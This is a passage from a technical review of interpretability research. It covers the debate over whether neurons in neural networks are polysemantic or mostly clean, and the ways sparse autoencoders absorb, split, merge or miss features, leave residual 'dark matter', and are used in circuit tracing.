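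Gradient training can therefore produce computation in superposition. But it didn't do so with the natural loss function for this task, and the original evidence came from an unnoticed detail of the setup. Language models are trained with a different loss on a much more complicated task, so it would be risky to conclude from these results that they do or don't compute in superposition.

### Why a neuron can respond to unrelated things

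Polysemantic neurons were the original evidence that trained networks use superposition, but they have several other possible causes.

- **Rotation.** Take two features with perpendicular directions and turn those directions by 45° relative to the neurons. One neuron now carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Both respond to both features, yet the directions don't overlap and turning them back recovers everything.
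- **Chance.** Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as Shi and colleagues report, studied networks with enough room to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on one neuron anyway, and regularisation or noise in training kept them there.
- **Arithmetic.** A small network can multiply x and y by using xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. A neuron that computes x + y then responds to two quantities that may have nothing to do with each other, even though the problem has only two dimensions.
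- **Hierarchy.** A neuron may detect something more general than the labels a researcher tries on it. If it responds to anything yellow, a list of its favourite images could include canola fields and taxis.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of their activations. These components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They gave a more complete account of the network than neurons did and were easier to interpret. This advantage doesn't require superposition, because the components are only a rotation of the activation space and can't outnumber its dimensions.

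### The case that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had worked with Chris Olah on *Zoom In* (2020), which described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 where a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now argues that they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads out that combination. He also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

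高 (2026) summarises the reinterpretation for the Chinese outlet Leiphone in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. According to 高, gradient tracing and ablation showed that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Cars also have fronts, so information about cars passes through these neurons before reaching the circuits for both cars and dogs. The mistake came from feature visualisation, which uses an optimiser to produce an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained many more dogs than cars, so the optimiser kept producing dogs.

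The field's best-known polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. He reached this conclusion by studying what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, and by keeping the optimiser close to the activations that real images produce.

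Cammarata also cites evidence from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied its last layer found almost no interpretable neurons. He added later architectural improvements, which other engineers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same. In the resulting network, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, and the earlier layers were broadly legible too. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

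Superposition predicts that unrelated features should start to share neurons when a network has too few. In an extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and trained the network from scratch, yet all ten neurons were interpretable. One covered curves and rings, which had previously taken ten detectors for different angles.

Both experiments fit the toy model better than they fit the idea that a crowded layer packs its features arbitrarily. As McGrath's calculation shows, the toy model merges features that are often active together, and curves at neighbouring angles are good candidates for this. The model predicts sharing between unrelated features mainly when both are rare, and a layer of curve detectors in an image network is not an obvious place to look for that. The retrained networks also differ from the original, so we can't infer from their legibility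 what the original was doing. Cammarata investigates that by retraining the original architecture and following its least legible neurons as they develop. He reports that they expand into neighbouring concepts, not arbitrary ones.

He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, and says it explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons. A neuron first detects one feature, then related features, then features related to those. In his example from a language model, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would take the neuron for an arbitrary mixture.

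For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

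### Other evidence for neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical companion that Goodfire published in November. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They removed the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations at every step, which raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activity into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were still polysemantic.

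They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A model given only the description distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. In the third test, agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The last two tests are more demanding than the first, because a description that is much too broad can still separate passages where the neuron fires from random text.

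Neurons may look even more coherent if we examine what they write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

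Some evidence suggests that neurons are useful units in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text, without any training. These neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' outputs as steering vectors worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

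### What the critics dispute

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says in a footnote. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation we count and how broad a "job" may be. Cammarata thinks the exact number matters much less than why things share a neuron. But whether those things are "related" is also a judgement, and a researcher who tries hard enough can connect almost any two things. The BERT experiment described earlier, where annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in single coordinates, suggests how generous such judgements can be.

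testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on the text used to obtain them. Interpretability is supposed to help with surprising behaviour, so a description should predict what a neuron does in unfamiliar situations, and should be more informative than simply reading the prompt. The post suggests testing neurons on random patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on strings known to cause odd behaviour, on system prompts and on jailbreaks. None of this shows that the descriptions would fail there. But a neuron that looks clean on ordinary documents could have another role that such documents rarely trigger.

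*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result more quantitatively by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
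| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's experiment left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although a better ranking of the neurons reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. It is not yet known whether this holds for Goodfire's model.

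These numbers show that understanding each neuron is not enough to understand a model's behaviour. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, explaining one token at this level of accuracy would take 286,000 lines. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret each one, but must also work out how they combine.

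### Different meanings of superposition

Part of the disagreement is about what "superposition" means. Cammarata argues against arbitrary packing, where a network puts unrelated features together simply because they don't interfere. The formal definition is broader. Suppose a model stores a million facts, each as a pattern over a few of its 100,000 neurons, and later layers can tell the facts apart. If we treat the facts as features, there are more features than neurons and their directions overlap, so they are in superposition by definition. Yet each neuron could still have a clear meaning, such as "John" or "the Gospels". Neurons with clear meanings are therefore strong evidence against arbitrary packing, but they are compatible with superposition in the broader sense.

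Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that superposition in both would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a decomposition of a model's weights in which the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons.

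The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, all writing into a vector of length 768. If each neuron wrote its own feature, the average squared overlap between those features would be at least 0.0013, by the bound given earlier. The same vector must also distinguish around 50,000 possible next tokens. So some features must overlap, unless most of those neurons and tokens don't count as separate features.

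Indirect evidence suggests that this overlap limits how well models perform. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, note that randomly spread directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If interference causes most of the loss, doubling the width m should roughly halve it. They treated tokens as the features, fitted data from open language models, and found that loss falls as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the predicted −1, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

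In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of dictionary latents with distant meanings but strongly interfering directions. In one example, steering a model along a latent for Beethoven changed its prediction in a sentence about trying a new recipe. This looks like the interference in the toy model, but similar pairs turned up in models with different architectures and training, which would be surprising if networks packed features arbitrarily. The evidence depends on the latents being correct, which is often doubtful even where superposition isn't the cause, as the next section explains.

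### What would decide the matter

The most direct test for neurons is a blind labelling study that mixes real neurons with random directions. Researchers would fix the activation threshold and the standard for "one job" in advance, and include the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. If labellers found a single job in 90% of neurons but in far fewer of the random directions, it would be hard to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's claim.

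In the toy model, features can share a dimension with little interference because they rarely occur together, but they interfere with each other when they do. Researchers could test for this interference in a trained model without relying on labels. They could write prompts that contain two concepts that activate the same neuron, and check whether the model makes errors that it doesn't make with either concept alone. If the model packed the concepts together arbitrarily, these errors should appear, and they should shrink when an intervention removes the overlap. If the concepts share a neuron because later layers treat them alike, there is much less reason to expect errors.

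The debate began with a claim about a circuit, and evidence from a circuit could revive that claim. Researchers would need to find a feature spread over neurons that mainly serve other purposes, find a later component that reads the feature back out, and show by intervention that the model depends on this arrangement. The car and dog neurons failed a test of this kind, but the small network trained with a fourth-power loss passes one.

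The strongest new evidence for Goodfire's position would come from successfully simulating many neurons at once. Recovering 73% of the damage from removing one neuron doesn't show what happens when descriptions replace a whole layer, because small errors could average out or build up. If a model still worked with most of its neurons simulated from their descriptions, including on text unlike that used to write them, the descriptions would be a substitute for the computation, which is level 4 on the ladder of claims.

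## Why do sparse dictionaries split, merge and miss features?

Researchers train sparse dictionaries in the hope of recovering the overlapping directions that superposition would produce. Whether they succeed depends on what the training rewards. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to minimise

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ]

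As before, h is an activation and ĥ is its reconstruction. E is an average over tokens, zᵢ is the strength at which latent i fires, dᵢ is that latent's direction, and λ is the weight of the penalty on activity. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Some designs have no penalty. A TopK dictionary, for example, keeps the k strongest latents at each token and sets the others to zero.

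This objective doesn't depend on how the network's later layers use h, or on whether a latent corresponds to one property. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. Even if a dictionary of the network's true features has a low loss, a different dictionary can have a lower one.

### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a simple hierarchy. Take a parent feature such as "starts with S" and a child feature such as "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent. Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation h is w₁ when only the parent is present and w₁ + w₂ when both are. Now consider dictionaries with two latents and a setting δ between 0 and 1:

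- The parent latent fires with strength (w₁ − δw₂)·h and writes w₁.
- The child latent fires with strength w₂·h and writes w₂ + δw₁.

When only the parent is present, the strengths are 1 and 0 and the output is w₁. When both are present, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both, the expected sum of the strengths is

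p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.2, this falls from 0.7 at δ = 0 to 0.5 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent does not activate on any input that contains the child, and the child latent adds both the parent and child directions to the reconstruction. The parent latent looks like a detector for "starts with S" but misses these inputs. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

Their proof leaves out the length factor in Templeton and colleagues' penalty. The child latent's direction has length √2 at δ = 1, so with that factor the penalty falls only to about 0.58. The penalty still falls steadily as δ rises, so a weaker incentive remains.

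Chanin and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries with four latents on activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature could occur only with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, an effect called absorption. When the rarer feature occurred with the common one only 95% of the time, the common feature's latent still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. TopK dictionaries also show absorption, because an inactive latent leaves one of the k places free for another latent.

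The earlier example, in which a latent for "short" fires in place of the "starts with S" latent, comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. As a detector, the S latent has an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

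Chanin and colleagues then had the model name the word's first letter and ablated one latent at a time. They measured the model's raw score for the right letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The model did represent and use the fact that "short" starts with S, so the error is in the dictionary.

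To measure how common absorption is, they look for tokens where the probe detects the letter but none of the letter's main latents fire. They count a token as a case of absorption if one latent aligned with the probe has by far the largest ablation effect. Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to the position where the model answers. A bigger limitation for auditing is that researchers must be able to label and probe the property, so the method can't find where a latent fails to fire for a property nobody thought to label.

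### Too many latents and too few

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary uses several latents for what a narrower one represents with one. Absorption is a harmful form of splitting, but splitting can also be harmless. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate latents for words that begin with "l" and with "L", which a researcher can easily find and combine.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, show that splitting can happen even when there is no finer concept to find. They generated points in 100 dimensions from two clusters, scattered randomly around the centres μ and −μ. Two latents are enough to record which cluster a point belongs to. They compared the best two-latent dictionary with a 1,000-latent dictionary whose directions they drew at random from a scaled copy of the data. The larger dictionary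 had a lower total loss at every strength of the sparsity penalty they tried. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain the result. The large dictionaries they trained on such data also used many latents.

The relative sizes of the cluster centre and the scatter suggest why. The vector μ has length 2, so the cluster centre contributes 4 to a point's expected squared length, while the scatter contributes 1 per dimension, or 100 in total. A dictionary can therefore reduce its squared error far more by fitting the scatter than by representing the property a person would care about. Something similar may explain the scattered latents for a two-valued property of the name-copying prompts, described earlier.

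A dictionary with too few latents merges features. Suppose the parent and child occur with the same probabilities as before, but the dictionary has only one latent. If that latent follows the parent exactly, it misses the child whenever the child occurs, and the expected squared error is 0.2. The direction with the smallest error is (2w₁ + w₂)/√5, which halves the error to 0.1 and raises the penalty only from 0.50 to 0.54. Unless λ is large, the best single latent is therefore a blend of the two features. They blend because they occur together. If they never did, the best latent would follow the more common one exactly. This merging is often called hedging, and Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of dictionaries.

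A dictionary can also miss a feature that matters to the network because another feature is slightly larger. Makelov and colleagues studied the queries of one attention head in the name-copying task. These contain both the name the model should give and the name it should avoid, and ablating either changes the output by about the same amount. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, dictionaries often had a latent for each of the 216 possible correct names, but never for more than 22 of the names to avoid. The vectors for the correct names are a little longer, and shrinking them produced more latents for the names to avoid. Squared error gives more weight to longer vectors, but a vector's length can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

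Adding latents doesn't reliably fix this. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In a sample of 10 million tokens, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents never fired. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million latents that fired, although better training might activate some of the others.

The sparsity level also changes what a latent detects. In Chanin and colleagues' letter tests, dictionaries with few active latents per token produced detectors with high precision and low recall, and less sparse dictionaries did the opposite. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. This balance also differed between letters, with rare ones such as "z" doing best in the sparsest dictionaries, so tuning the sparsity for one feature may make the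 latents for others worse. No setting matched the accuracy of the linear probe.

### Testing dictionaries on board games

Besides first letters, researchers can test dictionaries on board games, which supply hundreds of properties with known values. This makes the chess study described earlier a useful benchmark. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 dictionaries on each of two small transformers, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. For chess they defined 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

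The dictionaries received two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the single best latent for each property, averaged over properties. Board reconstruction can use several latents to detect the same piece on the same square. It marks the piece as present if any latent with at least 95% precision for that piece and square fires. The table shows the best score any dictionary achieved, next to the linear probes' scores.

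| Game | Coverage: dictionary | Coverage: probes | Reconstruction: dictionary | Reconstruction: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A dictionary could score about 0.5 without missing any property entirely, because a latent that gives no false alarms but detects only a third of the cases has an F1 of 0.5. The score of 0.48 is therefore not the share of properties that the dictionary found. The much higher reconstruction scores suggest that such partial detection is widespread. A latent for a common arrangement of pieces detects each piece in it without false alarms, but misses those pieces in other arrangements. Several such latents together can recover most of the board.

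The comparison is somewhat unfair to dictionaries, because the probes were trained with labels for properties the researchers chose, and the network may not represent "knight on f3" as a unit. Even so, the gap in reconstruction noted earlier remains when several latents can jointly represent a property. Karvonen and colleagues also found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents beat those with 4,096 on both board scores, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, which are often the only measures researchers have for a language model.

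### Are the latents unique?

A list of a network's features shouldn't depend on how the dictionary was trained. Sparsity rules out most of the invertible transformations discussed earlier. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the only exact symmetries of a sparse autoencoder are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive factors. Approximate symmetries can remain within groups of latents that tend to fire together.

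*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents are complete (no features are missing) and atomic (they don't break down into smaller units). To test completeness, it inserted latents from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 small into a smaller one. Latents whose cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Latents with a similarity above 0.7 to an existing latent tended to make the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, so they had to replace their counterparts instead. Adding some latents and swapping others made it possible to move step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and on average each step reduced the error.

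The larger dictionaries also contained latents that each resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two firing each time. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

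Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's directions. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These parts are often interpretable and similar to latents in smaller dictionaries. However, the second autoencoder has the same kind of objective as the first, so there is no better reason to think its units are atomic. The results also don't show that the network itself builds "Einstein" out of these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

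The other test is to train the same dictionary again from different random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this with identical data in the same order. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the second run. For a dictionary of about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% did. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of these are interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. Its closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.10.

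Earlier studies reported that more than 90% of latents recur between runs, but Paulo and Belrose point out that those studies used smaller dictionaries with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, while their own main results are for TopK. In their comparison on GPT-2, dictionaries with a penalty agreed more between runs than TopK dictionaries did. Their criterion is also strict, since two latents count as shared only if they are each other's match by both the weights that read from the activation and the direction they write, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. They suggest that different runs may approximate the same curved feature with different sets of directions.

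*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares the written directions of latents across 96 runs of a TopK dictionary with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near the average. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

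The unstable latents also affect the model's predictions less on average. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and their explanations more often mention fragments of words. To compensate for the difference in firing, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the unstable ones still harmed predictions much less. But an average over ordinary text could hide a rare latent that has a large effect in a few situations, and those may be the situations an auditor cares about.

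### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Two runs can learn entirely different latents that span the same space. For example, one run might learn four perpendicular unit vectors a, b, c and d, while another learns (a+b+c+d)/2, (a+b−c−d)/2, (a−b+c−d)/2 and (a−b−c+d)/2. The second set is also perpendicular and spans the same four dimensions. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the other, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

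Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this often happens. In a synthetic test, they placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Over repeated runs, the dictionaries found the 80 almost every time but recovered individual features in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also describe the unstable latents from other runs well.

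The GPT-2 subspaces have many more dimensions than a plane. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents spread over about 59 to 65% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A researcher can learn little about what any one latent represents from agreement on so large a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for a mechanism but have not proved that it produces every unstable latent.

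A possible counterexample comes from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared groups of latents for certain protein motifs between runs. When the paper matched latents by when they fire, the motif subspaces overlapped by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while latents for individual amino acids overlapped by 0.36. Matching the amino-acid latents by direction instead raised their overlap to 0.85, so the matching method makes a large difference here.

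Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects on the network either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) checks whether ablating matched latents from different runs changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share next to the share of pairs with a high cosine similarity.

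### What the remedies assume

Design choices can make dictionaries considerably more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 to compare several designs. These included JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, and nested TopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct the activation at several levels of sparsity at once.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
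|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Nested TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The most stable design reconstructs the activations worst. Based on the letter tests, allowing more latents to fire should reduce absorption, but in the two TopK rows it also appears to make the dictionary depend more on its starting weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries regularising the dictionary's weights instead.

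Another kind of nesting puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. This discourages absorption, as the parent and child example shows. Suppose the first group contains only the parent latent. On an input with both features, that group's squared reconstruction error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. With p₁₁ = 0.2 and the two reconstruction errors weighted equally, complete absorption adds 0.2 to the reconstruction loss and reduces the penalty by 0.2λ, so it raises the total loss when λ is below 1.

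But a first group with one latent is the same as the narrow dictionary in the merging example, so its best latent blends parent and child. Nesting can therefore replace some absorption with merging. Nesting also assumes that a network's features form a hierarchy from general to specific, and that the designer has chosen group sizes that fit that hierarchy.

Karvonen and colleagues changed the penalty to a sum of zᵢ raised to a power that falls from 1 to 0.2 during training, so that it gets closer to counting active latents and depends less on how strongly they fire. This improved coverage to about the level of a design that needs 50% more computation. It doesn't remove the reason for absorption, because the absorbed solution still uses one latent where the unabsorbed solution uses two.

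Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was competitive on standard interpretability tests. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

Pooling assumes that latents that recur are better. That is reasonable if errors are random, but absorption isn't, since the objective favours it in every run. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in dictionaries with a ReLU and a penalty, the most stable design in the table. When Makelov and colleagues retrained their dictionaries with other seeds or data, the scattered latents for the two-valued property were also more alike than chance would predict. Comparing runs can therefore expose arbitrary latents, but not a mistake that all the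 runs share.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This works when the researcher has labelled examples to judge the sizes by. Someone who uses a dictionary to look for unknown features has no such examples, so they can't tell whether a missing latent means the network lacks that feature.

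## What do dictionaries leave unexplained, and what does that cost in use?

Even good latents rebuild an activation only approximately. The residual is the activation minus its reconstruction:

e = h − ĥ

Researchers call what a dictionary leaves out "dark matter", but they use the name for three measurements that can't be compared:

- The missing variance is the average squared length of e divided by the variance of h. It is an average over ordinary text, and it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.
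- Influence through error nodes comes from a diagram of how a model produced one particular output. It is the share of the influence on that output that traces back to residuals, so it weights each direction by its effect on the output.
- The share of unexplained prompts depends on a person, who studies such diagrams and judges which of them give a satisfying account.

A residual with little variance can account for much of the influence on a particular answer. A person can also fail to understand a diagram with almost no residual, because the descriptions of its latents are too coarse or because the answer depends on attention, which these diagrams don't explain.

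### Is the residual just noise?

The residual can be partly predicted from the activation, so it is not all noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted it using linear regressions on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length in most settings, though less in the first and last few layers. They explained only 15 to 72% of the variance in the residual vector itself.

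A residual might be predictable because the dictionary lacks whole features. For example, let h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the dictionary has latents only for w₁ and w₂. The residual is then f₃w₃ = (w₃·h)w₃, which is a linear function of h, so a linear regression can predict it. If f₃ is always 0 or 1, the residual's squared length is f₃ = w₃·h, which is also linear in h.

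Linear maps can't reproduce every error. Suppose f₂ varies between 0 and 1 and its latent fires only above 0.5. The residual then contains f₂w₂ when f₂ is below the threshold and nothing when it is above.

Engels and colleagues split the residual into the part that a linear map of the activation h predicts and a "nonlinear" remainder. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, so the team checked whether this shrinkage produced the linear part. If it had, the predicted residual would point almost exactly along h, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

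A new dictionary trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, while one trained on the linear part left 54%. The nonlinear part's dictionary also had latents that were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the linear part contains more features that the original dictionary had not yet learned.

In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries with the same sparsity, but the nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same share of the activation's variance. The total error fitted a curve that levels off above zero, so if the trend continues, adding latents will never remove the error completely.

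This floor is an extrapolation, and it holds for a fixed sparsity of about 60 active latents per token. The nonlinear part shrank when more latents could fire, and in some other layers it also seemed to shrink with width. The floor doesn't prove that the network has features that aren't directions, because the dictionary can create nonlinear errors, as the threshold example shows. Engels and colleagues tested part of this explanation by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Because the search used the same dictionary directions, a different training objective might still reduce the nonlinear part.

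They also found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a researcher can estimate which tokens a larger dictionary will reconstruct badly before training it.

### How to build an attribution graph

The residual becomes more troublesome when researchers use dictionaries to trace a computation through many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for doing this at Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^k is the list of latent activations at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

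ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} D^{k→l} a^k

where D^{k→l} contains the directions that layer k's latents write at layer l. To explain the model's answer to one prompt, they then proceed as follows:

1. They run the prompt and replace every MLP output with its prediction plus an error term, the difference between the true output and the prediction. The modified model then gives exactly the original answer.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. The input to each latent is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.
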